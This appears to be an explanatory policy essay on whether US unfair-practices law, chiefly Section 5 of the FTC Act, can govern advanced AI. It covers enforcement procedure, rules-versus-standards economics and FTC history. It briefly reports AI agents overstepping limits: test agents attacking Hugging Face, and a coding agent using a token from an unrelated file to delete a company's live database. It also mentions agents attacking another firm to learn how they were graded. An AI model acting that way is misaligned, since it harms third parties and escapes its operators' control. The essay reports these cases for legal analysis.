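# Whether existing unfair-practices law can govern advanced AI without new statutes

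## What unfair-practices authority is and how it is enforced

Unfair-practices authority is the general power of American officials to act against businesses that deceive people or treat them unfairly. Federal authority rests on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a 1914 law that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. Every state has a comparable statute. These laws mostly don't mention specific technologies. Officials apply the laws' general wording case by case, and the FTC has used the same short passage of federal law against mislabelled underwear, careless data security and fake online reviews.

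A sharp dispute arose in the autumn of 2026 over whether that power is enough to govern advanced AI or legislators need to write new statutes. The dispute concerns general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, and the agents that developers build on them. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task by running code, sending messages or operating other software, with little supervision of each step. Agents can harm people who never bought or used them. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform on which people share AI models.

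Several firms may contribute to one such act. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) describes a smaller incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. A coding agent ran into a credential problem, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database, all in about nine seconds. Anthropic had made the model and Cursor the coding tool. PocketOS had left the token where the agent could find it, and the cloud provider's system did not require confirmation. Under a general law, officials have to work out afterwards which of these companies, if any, acted unlawfully.

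### Khan, Ferguson and the call for statutes

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to January 2025, has long held that existing law covers AI companies. "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books," she said in April 2023 (O'Brien, 2023). In a post on X on 13 September 2026, she wrote that enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives over "dangerous, unvetted, or defective products" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *A Reminder From Lina Khan*).

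The post also drew on a less familiar part of Section 5, the ban on unfair methods of competition. Under Khan's theory, a developer competes unfairly if it does something dangerous knowing that its rivals may feel compelled to do the same. Her precedent was *FTC v. R. F. Keppel & Bro.*, a 1934 Supreme Court decision about a company that sold sweets to children in packages with an element of gambling. The Court objected to competition that made rivals lose business unless they took up "a practice which they are under a powerful moral compulsion not to adopt". A race between AI companies resembles this, but a court would have to extend the precedent considerably to cover the release of an undertested model.

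Andrew Ferguson, the current chair, disagrees with Khan on much else but gave a similar answer at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, Ferguson said that this was not the time for new laws. He said it might be time to consider new powers once officials conclude that product liability and consumer protection law fall short, but even then legislators should not listen only to the established companies. He also objected to describing agents as independent actors. When someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" According to Brinsa, Ferguson said companies have claimed that a system escaped human control when the audit trails later showed it following instructions. He suggested that the FTC's authority over firms that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers.

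The two chairs agree only in part. In April 2026 Ferguson told a Senate committee that the FTC should not "become the general all-purpose AI regulator" (Hughes, 2026, *US FTC shouldn't be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says*). He did commit to acting against deceptive claims about AI and fraud that AI makes easier (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). Two years earlier, as a commissioner, he had dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that the maker of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will break the law with it. Under his chairmanship the FTC set the Rytr order aside in December 2025. In August the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described the resulting policy as a "dual approach" of pursuing companies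 that lie about what their AI can do and holding back from cases about what it can do. Khan would charge a company for releasing an unvetted product, whereas Ferguson has looked for direction, knowledge and demonstrated harm. The Austin remarks moved him towards Khan's position on agents, though perhaps less far than the headlines suggested, since a company that instructs an agent to attack something in a test is directing it.

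Khan thinks prosecutors can act under existing law now and that legislators should act too, whereas Ferguson would turn to new statutes only if existing law fails. "Congress needs to legislate," she said in a television interview on 4 October, which ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) summarises. She pointed to railroads, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power as technologies that Americans had learned to govern. She also advised viewers to take reports of the FTC's new investigation into AI companies "with a huge grain of salt", because Ferguson has said that President Trump alone decides what the agency does.

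Others think the wait itself does damage. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) draw on the idea of technical debt in software, the mounting cost of building on hasty fixes. They argue that a government builds up a similar debt when it stretches laws written for other industries, and that AI adds to it because the models depend on data brokers, cloud services and search engines that Congress never properly regulated either. They want Congress to rebuild the underlying regulation and create a new expert agency. Bill Baer and Tom Wheeler, who led federal antitrust enforcement and the Federal Communications Commission respectively under President Obama, argue in *Too little, too late* that enforcement after the fact cannot keep pace with technology markets. They are writing about antitrust, where cases are notoriously slow, so their point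 applies to consumer protection only to the extent that its cases are slow too.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive asked for antitrust permission so that rivals could coordinate a slower pace of development. Ferguson responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that lobby for regulation and an exemption at once. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported this as his personal opinion. Alvaro Bedoya, a former Democratic commissioner, was just as wary and spoke of a "cartel of billionaire AI companies".

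### The words of Section 5

Section 5 prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" when they are "in or affecting commerce". The first phrase dates from 1914 and chiefly concerns harm to rivals and markets. Congress added the second in 1938 so that the FTC could protect consumers without first showing harm to a competitor. Most of the argument over AI concerns this second phrase, which covers two separate offences, unfairness and deception.

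Deception is a claim, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choices. A shop that sells a polyester blanket as pure wool deceives its customers, even if the blanket is warm and nobody complains. The claim can be implied. In a policy statement on AI proposed in 2026, the FTC included both implied and express claims about how well a system works. A broken public promise can also be deceptive. When AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House on 29 September, Trump called it "morally" binding, but Zweifel-Keegan points out that the FTC could act against a signatory that broke its commitments.

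A practice is unfair, even if it involves no false statement, when it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. For example, a company that charges people's stored cards for goods they never ordered may have told them nothing untrue, but they lose money, they had no chance to refuse, and the practice benefits no one else. Congress wrote this test into the Act in 1994, after a long dispute over how freely the FTC could call practices unfair. The test applies only to acts or practices, not to unfair methods of competition, so Khan's *Keppel* argument, if a court accepted it, would offer a way around the test.

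The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive or injure anyone. This matters for AI agents because some other laws require proof of intent. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee in autumn 2026 that the main federal hacking statute, which applies to a person who "intentionally" gains access to a computer, is a poor fit for harm caused by an autonomous agent.

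Section 5 exempts some businesses, including banks, airlines and genuine non-profits, but it generally covers AI providers, according to the International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre that has criticised the FTC's proposed policy on AI on other grounds. The agency's jurisdiction over the leading developers is therefore not much in dispute.

### A case from start to finish

An FTC case usually begins in private. Staff open an investigation and send a civil investigative demand, a subpoena for documents, written answers or testimony that the agency can issue before it files a case. The FTC can send one to anyone who may hold relevant evidence, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In September 2026, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*, the agency planned to send demands to Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a research group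 that had examined incidents for both companies. A recipient can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand. If the recipient refuses to answer, the FTC has to ask a federal court to order compliance.

If the evidence seems strong enough, the commissioners vote on a complaint, the formal statement of charges. They need "reason to believe" that the company has broken the law, which is a good deal less than proof. From there the FTC can take either of two routes:

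- **Inside the agency.** An administrative law judge holds a trial, the losing side may appeal to the commissioners, and they can order the company to stop. The company can then take the order to a federal court of appeals.
- **In federal district court.** The FTC asks a judge for an injunction. Since 2021, when the Supreme Court decided *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, it cannot use this route to win money back for consumers. Refunds depend on a separate provision with conditions of its own, such as the breach of a specific FTC rule.

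Most companies facing FTC action settle before trial by signing a consent order, in which they accept binding duties, usually without admitting a violation and without a court ruling on the law. The FTC publishes the proposed order, takes public comments for thirty days and then decides whether to make it final. The orders typically last twenty years. They may require a company to run a security programme and pay for outside assessments of it, or to delete data it should not have collected. In some cases the FTC has required model deletion, in which a company must destroy a model or algorithm it built with unlawfully obtained data.

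The FTC ordinarily cannot obtain a fine for a first violation of Section 5. Once a company is under an order, a court can fine it more than $50,000 for each violation, and each day of a continuing violation may count separately. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken a 2012 order. The prospect of two decades under such an order is a serious deterrent to a company that plans to stay in business. It is less useful against a harm so large that preventing the first occurrence is what matters, and people who fear that kind of harm from AI tend to be the ones who want new statutes.

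### State laws

State attorneys general enforce the state unfair-practices laws. Many of these statutes copy Section 5 almost word for word, and in some states the courts look to federal decisions when they interpret them. Others are broader, such as California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business act. Because it covers "unlawful" acts, a business that breaks almost any other law can also violate this one. New York's general statute was narrower, covering only deception until legislators extended it to unfair and abusive conduct in 2025.

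Remedies differ as well as wording. Only the FTC can sue under Section 5, but most states also let injured consumers sue under state law. California's attorney general can seek civil penalties for a first offence, without an earlier order. The 1994 test binds only the FTC, so a state court may accept a looser standard of unfairness. A developer with customers in every state therefore answers to dozens of enforcers, who may interpret similar wording differently. The National Law Review describes the result as few settled rules on AI and many potential investigators, whose legal theories overlap and sometimes conflict.

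### What a specific AI law would add

Section 5 is a standard, a legal command in general terms whose content is decided when someone applies it. AI-specific laws explicitly set duties for AI developers or systems, and many of those duties are rules, whose content legislators decide in advance. For example, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

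A bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced after the 2026 hacks shows how a specific statute would differ from Section 5. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies that operate AI models to be able to shut them down and cut off users' access, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains. Under Section 5, the FTC could perhaps argue that running a powerful agent without an off switch is unfair. It would have to show that injury had followed or was likely, that consumers could not avoid it, and that benefits did not outweigh it, and the company could contest each point. Under the bill, the missing switch would itself be a violation, even before anyone was harmed. The drawback is that legislators must correctly predict which precautions matter, since a company could install a perfect off switch and still run its tests in a badly sealed environment.

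The wording of the laws alone can't settle the choice between these approaches, and the other evidence is partial. Economists have worked out when standards outperform rules, but their answers depend on assumptions about how often a harm recurs and how well courts judge it, which for AI are largely guesses. The FTC's history includes both long overreach and sharp retreat, but in markets for very different products. Court decisions on data security are the closest precedent because companies had to answer for weaknesses that outsiders exploited, but the harm from stolen card numbers is easier to measure than the risk from an AI agent. The settlements deal with AI directly but leave the FTC's legal theory untested in court. A change of leadership at the agency shows how much enforcement depends on who applies the same words, but it is much weaker evidence of where a court would stop either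 chair. The 2026 lawsuits raise the question about dangerous models most directly, but judges have yet to answer it. The specific AI laws that might serve as a comparison are too new to have much of an enforcement record.

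## What economic theory says about broad standards and specific rules

Economists compare rules and standards by who decides what a law requires, and when. Under a standard such as Section 5, enforcers and judges decide, and companies have to guess what a judge will say. Working out what the law requires takes effort under either approach, so the choice between them depends largely on how often people will need the answer.

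In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, Ehrlich and Posner (1974) weighed the costs of making laws precise against the benefits. A precise law costs more to draft, especially in a legislature where many members must agree on each detail, and it will fit some cases badly. But disputes are cheaper to settle, and people can more easily see how to behave.

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is set. A legislature could write a speed table that varied by road, weather and vehicle, while a judge applying "reasonable speed" could look only at the speedometer. So if a 55-mile-an-hour limit catches harmless drivers, the reason may be that it is too simple, not that it is a rule. For Kaplow, rules differ from standards in that their content is set before people act rather than afterward. This makes rules more costly to create and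 standards more costly to apply, both for courts judging past conduct and for people planning what to do. The timing also affects behavior, because more people will act on a law's requirements when they can find them out cheaply.

### When a rule pays for itself

Suppose a rule costs 50 units to write and 0.2 units each time someone applies it to a case, while a standard costs 5 to write and 1 per case. After *n* cases the rule has cost 50 + 0.2*n* and the standard 5 + *n*. These totals are equal at about 56 cases, so the rule is cheaper only if it is applied to more cases than that.

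Now suppose the technology changes so fast that legislators must rewrite the rule every two years. Over six years they pay the 50 three times, so the rule costs 150 + 0.2*n*, and the break-even point rises to about 181 cases. That is about 30 cases a year, up from about nine. On these figures, the economic argument that fast change favours standards is strong.

These figures are invented, though, and cover only the costs of officials and courts. For every case an enforcer brings, many other companies have to work out whether their own conduct is legal. If 100 companies do so per case, and an answer costs each of them 0.01 under the rule and 0.05 under the standard, each case adds 1.2 to the total cost of the rule and 6 to that of the standard. The rule then pays for itself much sooner.

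Standards can also become cheaper to apply with use. When a court publishes its reasons for holding one company liable, other companies learn something about their own legal position, and the next case is easier to argue. If the standard's cost per case fell from 1 to 0.5 after the first 20 cases, the break-even point would rise from 56 cases to about 117.

| Assumptions | Break-even number of cases |
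|---|---|
| Rule written once, costs of officials and courts only | 56 |
| Rule written three times in six years | 181 |
| Rule written once, companies' costs included | 9 |
| Rule written three times, companies' costs included | 30 |
| Rule written once, standard gets cheaper after 20 cases | 117 |

Precedent lowers the cost of applying a broad standard only when courts issue rulings, which consent orders don't provide. So AI developers have probably benefited less from the FTC's past cases than they would have from the same number of court judgments.

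The example also leaves out harm. A company that finds it expensive to predict how a court will read a standard may go ahead without legal advice, and people may be hurt before any enforcer has said what the law required. If one avoidable accident costs 10,000 units, the difference between 56 cases and 181 hardly matters. The better law is then the one that gets companies to take the right precautions sooner.

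### How far fast change favours standards

*Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025), a paper about copyright in the text used to train language models, cites Kaplow and favors standards. It concedes that rules would give developers and copyright holders much-needed clarity, but warns that they can quickly become obsolete as the technology changes. As a middle course, it points to cybersecurity and environmental cases, where courts can use existing technical guidelines from agencies or standards bodies to define what a broad standard requires. Companies can read the guidelines before they act, and experts can revise them without a new statute.

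Thresholds, which decide what companies a law covers, seem to be the part of AI rules most likely to become outdated. As of January 2025, most thresholds in AI law measured the computation used to train a model, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, also set a threshold of $100 million in training costs. The report describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what officials can measure. Computation is a proxy for dangerous ability, and it can become a less accurate one over time.

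*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explored how that might happen to the EU AI Act, which places special obligations on models that pose "systemic risk". The paper considered what would follow if developers stopped getting large gains from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. It predicted that many more companies would then build frontier models, in new ways, and that the EU's AI Office would struggle to oversee them all. If developers also learned to get much more ability out of the same computation, a fixed computation threshold would miss models that its drafters would have wanted to cover.

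However, fast change also makes standards less effective. A judgment about a chatbot that gave bad answers in 2024 may offer little guidance on an agent that broke into another company's servers in 2026. If each case raises new technical questions, cases remain expensive to decide, precedent loses much of its value, and both companies and officials have to guess how the law applies.

Some rules go out of date more slowly than others. SB 53's duty to report safety incidents doesn't depend on how anyone trains a model, so it could remain useful through several generations of technology. The cost of revising a rule also depends on who does it. If an expert agency could make each update for 10 units instead of 50, the break-even point over six years would be about 81 cases rather than 181. Fast change is therefore a good reason to keep technical thresholds out of statutes or let an agency revise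 them, but a much weaker reason to do without rules on reporting, record-keeping or shutdown.

### Liability after harm and regulation before it

Rules and standards differ in when officials settle the content of the law. Whether officials step in before harm or hold companies liable afterwards is a separate choice. Police enforce a speed limit before anyone crashes, while courts usually consider "reasonable care" after someone has. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) identifies four factors that bear on this choice: how much companies and officials each know about the risk, whether a company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Shavell concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents and that direct regulation suits serious hazards to health or the environment.

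*Liability for accidents* (Shavell 2008) models a company that spends *x* on precautions, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. Society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)*h* is as small as possible. If the company must pay *h* whenever the accident happens, it minimizes the same sum and so chooses the precautions that are best for society. Under a negligence standard, it pays only if it took less than due care. As long as courts set due care at the level that minimizes the sum, the company will take exactly that much.

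Section 5 doesn't match this picture exactly, because the FTC may act when injury is merely likely and usually obtains an order rather than damages. But its cases tend to follow complaints or incidents, so liability is the closer comparison. Two examples help show what the four factors imply for AI. One is a chatbot that misleads its users, perhaps by inventing a refund policy or overstating its skill at diagnosis. The other is a model that could help someone cause mass deaths, for example by designing a pathogen.

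Companies usually know more about their products than officials do. This favours liability, because a company that expects to pay for harm will use what it knows to prevent it. Shavell points out that liability may also work better than regulation when victims naturally notice harm and how it came about. In the chatbot case, a customer who never receives a promised refund will notice, but someone who follows poor medical advice may not. The developer of the dangerous model also knows it best, but governments know more about pathogens and about the people who might want one. Officials know so little about the models that, if they regulated now, they could easily require the wrong precautions. This is an argument for starting with rules that make developers disclose test results and incidents.

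A company has too little reason to be careful if it could cause more harm than it could ever pay for. Most companies that run chatbots, apart from some small start-ups, could cover the harm from a misleading answer. But even a very rich company may be unable to pay for mass harm. Suppose that spending $200 million would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The precaution is worth $500 million to society. But a company with assets of $300 billion can't lose more than that, so the precaution is worth only $150 million to the company, which saves money by skipping it. Liability fails here even if courts make no mistakes, because the company has already taken the worst possible judgment into account.

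Few people will sue over a $30 loss, so a company that misleads a million users may never face most of them in court. Shavell proposes raising damages to make up for this, so that a company that pays for only one harm in five should pay five times the harm when it does. A public enforcer can also bring one case on behalf of everyone, which is a large part of the reason for having an FTC. But limits on the FTC's fines and refunds leave Section 5 well short of Shavell's formula unless a state's penalties make up the difference. Victims of the dangerous model would have trouble proving their case. They might have to trace an outbreak back through an attacker to one of several models, and the developer would say the attacker could have learned the same thing elsewhere.

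Lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. But those costs arise only when something goes wrong, whereas regulators normally check compliance whether or not harm occurs, as Shavell (2012) argues in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. Thousands of businesses now run chatbots, and investigating the ones that attract complaints is far cheaper than inspecting them all. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, a 1994 book chapter, finds that liability is also more effective for very unlikely events, because writing and enforcing regulations takes so much time and money. It also warns that liability works poorly when companies are too poor to pay for the harm they cause. A mass-casualty risk from AI may be both very unlikely and too costly for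 the company to cover. Here the inability to pay seems to matter more, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models and inspecting them is cheap compared with the possible loss.

The four factors broadly support using existing law against the misleading chatbot, with doubts about small losses, and regulating the dangerous model in advance. Both methods can be used for AI as a whole. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell found that neither method is always better and that using both is generally best. A regulator doesn't know how risky each company is, so a uniform requirement will be too strict for some and too lax for others. If the regulator sets a modest minimum, liability can push the riskier companies to do more, and the minimum still binds companies that couldn't pay damages or expect to escape suit.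 On this reasoning, a specific AI law should set a minimum standard while Section 5 continues to apply, and that standard can be less demanding than it would need to be alone.

Negligence law leaves a gap even when it otherwise works. Shavell notes that courts judge how carefully a company acts but seldom how much of the activity it undertakes, and mentions research and development as something a negligence standard would struggle to cover. A developer that tests each model as thoroughly as a court would require does not have to pay for the harm its models still cause, so the remaining risk gives it no financial reason to train fewer models or train them more slowly. Rules about testing have the same gap. To close it, a legislature would have to limit what companies may build or make them pay for harm regardless of fault.

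### Guesswork, evasion and incumbents

Supporters of standards say enforcers can learn from incidents nobody predicted. Few legislators drafting a law in 2024 would have thought to forbid the agents a developer is testing from attacking another company to find out how they were being graded, but a general ban on unfair practices might already cover the developer's failure to contain the agents.

A drawback of broad standards is that companies have to guess what enforcers will later learn. Under negligence law, a company's expected liability jumps from nothing to the full cost of an accident when it falls below due care. A company unsure what due care requires may therefore spend too much on precautions, a result Shavell credits to the law professor Richard Craswell and the economist John Calfee. But if verdicts look almost random, extra care does little to reduce liability, and a company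 may take too little. Vague law could thus lead one developer to withdraw a useful medical assistant and another to release an agent it had barely tested. Companies in the data-security cases similarly argued that the FTC had not given them fair notice of what it required.

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 1997) discusses how people devise schemes to get around simple legal commands. A developer facing a $100 million threshold, for example, could stop at $99 million or divide a project between two affiliates. A more detailed rule could block those schemes but would cost more. Companies can also game standards. If every large developer skips the same expensive test, a judge may see skipping it as ordinary practice and find it reasonable.

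Rules may also entrench large companies. Much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a company's size, and a big developer can spread it over more customers. Established companies can also lobby for requirements they already meet, which is why Ferguson urged suspicion of companies that ask for regulation. Exempting small developers reduces their cost disadvantage but doesn't prevent this lobbying. Standards also favour large companies, which can hire former FTC lawyers and survive a long investigation, whereas a start-up may settle a case it could have won.

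### What the theory predicts

The historical record can test these arguments. If Kaplow is right about recurrence, we should find that the FTC or Congress replaced the general words of Section 5 with rules for recurring frauds and left unusual conduct to case-by-case enforcement. If standards grow clearer with use, companies in later data-security cases should have had much less reason to plead surprise than those in the earliest cases, and companies that were never sued should have adopted the terms that recur in consent orders. If they didn't, settlements have been a poor substitute for judgments.

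Shavell's analysis implies that Section 5 should work best against solvent companies whose customers notice the harm, and worst where the injury is enormous, remote or hard to trace. Companies should also find it harder to predict how Section 5 applies when a new FTC chair interprets the same words differently, since they then have to anticipate election results as well as court rulings. If fast change favours standards, officials using Section 5 should act on new kinds of AI harm sooner than officials using specific AI laws, but testing this would require measuring how long each takes to act.

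The costs in these models have to be measured, and nobody has measured the 50 or the 0.2 used in the worked example. Changing one assumption there moved the break-even point from 56 cases to 9. The probability and size of a disaster caused by AI are even more uncertain. The models also compare a competently written rule with a competently enforced standard, but Congress may pass a bad rule or none, and an agency may have a sound standard but lack the staff or the will to use it. If Congress is unlikely to act, the realistic alternative to Section 5 is a long wait for a statute, and the formulas don't account for that wait.

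## What the history shows: expansion, backlash and codification, 1914–1994

When Congress wrote the FTC Act in 1914, it banned "unfair methods of competition" in general terms instead of listing the practices it wanted to forbid. It left a new commission, under the courts' supervision, to work out what the phrase covered. The committee that settled the final text had rejected a list as "an endless task", and the FTC explained in a 1980 policy statement that any list would soon go out of date and dishonest traders would find the gaps in it. People who want to govern AI through Section 5 of the Act make much the same argument today.

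The Constitution forbids Congress to give away its power to legislate. According to the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, members believed that courts would accept a loosely worded ban and that it would give the FTC enough guidance. They also balanced the broad wording with modest powers. The FTC could order a company to stop a practice, but it had to ask a court to enforce the order. *The Folklore of Unfairness* (2021), by the law professor Luke Herrine, describes the Act as a compromise between legislators who wanted an agency that could set the limits of fair competition and others who wanted one that mainly gathered and shared information.

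The FTC's founders had merchants and manufacturers in mind, yet five of its first ten cases concerned misleading claims to consumers. So did 427 of the 846 orders it had issued by 1928. Herrine suggests that such cases were easy to prove and that rivals were glad to report one another. In *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), the Supreme Court upheld an order against a company that sold underwear as "Merino" when some of it was only a tenth wool. The Court said the false label took trade away from honest makers.

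### Raladam, Keppel and the 1938 amendment

That reasoning protected consumers only by way of competitors, and in 1931 the Supreme Court made it a limit on the FTC's power. Raladam sold a thyroid preparation as a safe cure for obesity. The FTC thought the advertising misleading and ordered the company to stop. In *FTC v. Raladam*, the Court was willing to assume that the advertising was misleading and dangerous to buyers, but it set the order aside because the FTC had not shown harm to any competitor. *Regulating Beyond the Rule of Reason* (MacLeod, 2023) recounts how courts repeatedly reversed the FTC in its first two decades when it called a practice unfair without finding unjustifiable harm to competition.

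The Raladam opinion also contains one of the best-known defences of open wording. The Court said that the meaning of unfair competition had to emerge through "the gradual process of judicial inclusion and exclusion". The FTC quoted this in 1980 to support its flexibility, even though it had lost the case.

*FTC v. Keppel*, the 1934 case about sweets and gambling on which Khan now relies, took a broader view of the FTC's power. The Court found no sign that Congress had meant to confine the FTC to "fixed and unyielding categories", and it upheld an order against a practice that was neither a fraud nor a step towards monopoly. But it left the final decision on the meaning of "unfair" to judges. After *Keppel* the FTC could act against new kinds of unfair competition, but *Raladam* still prevented it from acting when a practice hurt only buyers.

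The Wheeler-Lea Act of 1938 removed that obstacle by adding the ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In Herrine's account, the Act grew out of a failed attempt to regulate food and drug advertising through the Food and Drug Administration. Business lobbies fought that plan for years, until the FTC's chairman proposed his own agency, which had weaker enforcement powers, as a more neutral regulator. Two drug scandals helped the bill advance. Legislators argued over who should police drug advertising and hardly discussed the new general ban. Senator Wheeler explained that an injured consumer would now be "of equal concern before the law" with a merchant injured by a dishonest rival.

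For a quarter of a century, the FTC rarely distinguished unfair practices from deceptive ones. J. Howard Beales (2003) writes in *The FTC's Use of Unfairness Authority* that the agency "largely ignored the word 'or'" and called conduct "unfair and deceptive" without saying which it was. Beales directed the FTC's consumer protection bureau when he wrote this, and officials and lawyers repeat his history of the unfairness power more often than any other.

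### From cigarettes to rule-making

In January 1964 the Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Seven days later the FTC proposed a rule on cigarette advertising. Its drafter was Richard Posner, then a commissioner's aide and later co-author of the 1974 paper on legal rulemaking. By July the FTC had a final rule, which required every pack and every advertisement to state that smoking "is dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases". To justify it, the commissioners said for the first time how they decided whether a practice was unfair. They asked three questions:

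- Does the practice offend public policy, as statutes, court decisions or other established sources express it, even if nobody had previously considered the practice unlawful?
- Is it immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous?
- Does it cause substantial injury to consumers, competitors or other businesses?

The rule never took effect. Congress asked the FTC to wait and in 1965 passed its own law, which required the milder warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", on packs only, and for some years barred any agency from demanding more. MacLeod, Brunins and Kertesz, in *Three Rules and a Constitution*, note that Congress did not require warnings close to the FTC's original until 1984. They add that in 2000 the Supreme Court held that the Food and Drug Administration had no power over tobacco, partly because Congress had responded to the 1964 rule by reserving the subject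 for itself. The FTC had produced a strong warning in six months under its general authority, while the specific statute that replaced it was weaker and shut other regulators out for decades. However, the tobacco companies had threatened to challenge the FTC's power to make the rule at all, an objection they could not make to an Act of Congress.

The 1964 criteria outlasted the rule, and the Supreme Court quoted them with apparent approval in *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson* (1972), a case about a company that supplied trading stamps to shops. The Court also compared the FTC to "a court of equity", which may look beyond the strict letter of the law to what is fair. The FTC lost the case on other grounds. MacLeod and colleagues treat the passage as a holding, while Beales calls it dicta, passing remarks that bind nobody. Beales's reading seems better, but the FTC treated the passage as permission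 to use the criteria. Because the Court had not said how to weigh them, officials could argue that any one was enough. On that view, the FTC could ban a practice as immoral or contrary to public policy without showing that it had hurt anyone or considering its benefits.

Congress then strengthened the FTC's powers. In 1969, reports by Ralph Nader's young investigators and the American Bar Association had attacked the agency as feeble, and President Nixon's appointees began to revive it. In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's power to make binding rules for whole industries, in a dispute over octane labels on petrol pumps. The Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975 confirmed that power for unfair and deceptive practices but made it harder to use. Most federal agencies need only publish a proposed rule and consider written comments. The FTC also had to hold a hearing where interested parties could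 cross-examine witnesses on disputed facts, and then explain how common the practice was, why it was unfair or deceptive and what the rule would cost. A court could strike the rule down if substantial evidence did not support it. In exchange, the FTC could seek penalties for a knowing first breach of a rule and refunds for people harmed by the breach, neither of which Section 5 allows on its own.

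In *The Obama FTC departed from its predecessors to the detriment of consumers*, Beales and Muris (2017) call what followed a "binge", with nearly one proposal a month. MacLeod and colleagues list 28 major rule-makings that began between 1969 and 1980. The FTC completed all seven that it proposed by 1971, including rules on octane labels, washing instructions for clothes and a cooling-off period for door-to-door sales. Of the 21 that it proposed from 1974 onwards, it completed six and abandoned fourteen, and a court struck down the remaining one.

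The early rules fit Kaplow's argument well, since each dealt with a simple abuse that affected thousands of customers in the same way. Many of the later ones tried to reshape an industry. The FTC dropped a rule on hearing aids in favour of individual cases, partly because its evidence did not show bad behaviour across the whole industry. It dropped another on mobile homes because the rule would have cost buyers twice what they might gain. But rulemaking procedure had also become more burdensome and the politics had changed, so the comparison does not show how much the later rules' greater ambition mattered. The later rules were also slow. The quickest of the six took two years, the funeral price rule seven and a rule on abusive credit contracts nine. If the FTC proposed a rule on AI agents now and took as long as it did on the slowest of these, it would finish in 2035.

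### The children's advertising proposal

Michael Pertschuk became FTC chairman in 1977 after fourteen years on the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee. Groups of parents, teachers, dentists and paediatricians had petitioned the agency about television advertising to children. The LPE Project's *Historicizing Consumer Protection* says Congress had also pressed it to act. In April 1978 the FTC opened a rule-making based on a 346-page staff report, which a federal appeals court later called "provocative" in *Association of National Advertisers Inc v. Federal Trade Commission*.

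Tracy Westen, the FTC official who ran the proceeding, described the proposal in a talk that he published as *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* (2006). Its main parts varied with the age of the child and the product:

- **Children too young to understand that an advertisement is trying to sell them something.** The FTC would ban all television advertising aimed at them.
- **Children of about eight to eleven, and sugary products that rot teeth.** The FTC would ban the advertisements, because children of that age know what an advertisement is but cannot weigh a sweet now against a filling later.
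- **Older children, and other sugary products such as soft drinks.** Advertisements could continue, but the companies would have to include nutritional warnings or pay for messages on the other side.

Beales calls this an attempt to ban all advertising to children, which is true only of the part about the youngest.

The staff argued that advertising to young children was both deceptive and unfair. They called it deceptive because a four-year-old who does not know what an advertisement is takes the cartoon tiger for a friend giving advice. Westen considered this a key legal basis and compared it to the FTC's old cases against actors who sold products in white coats without saying that they were not doctors. To show unfairness, the staff cited laws that protect minors, such as those that let them escape contracts, and traced the tradition back to the Code of Hammurabi. The 1964 criteria invited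 this kind of appeal to public policy. Mnookin and Foote (1980), writing while the matter was still open, complained that the FTC had relied mainly on unfairness, which had few precedents, when the law of deception was better settled and more confining. They quoted Pertschuk's "conviction" that such advertising was "inherently unfair".

Before the FTC had published the proposal, a *Washington Post* editorial of 1 March 1978 called it a "preposterous intervention" that would make the agency "a great national nanny". (Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) applies the phrase to the FTC's proposal on AI accuracy.) In his 1981 lecture *Stoning the National Nanny*, Pertschuk said he had calculated that few members of Congress would side with junk-food advertisers against the family. But the editorial, from a newspaper he considered friendly, cast the FTC as interfering with parents.

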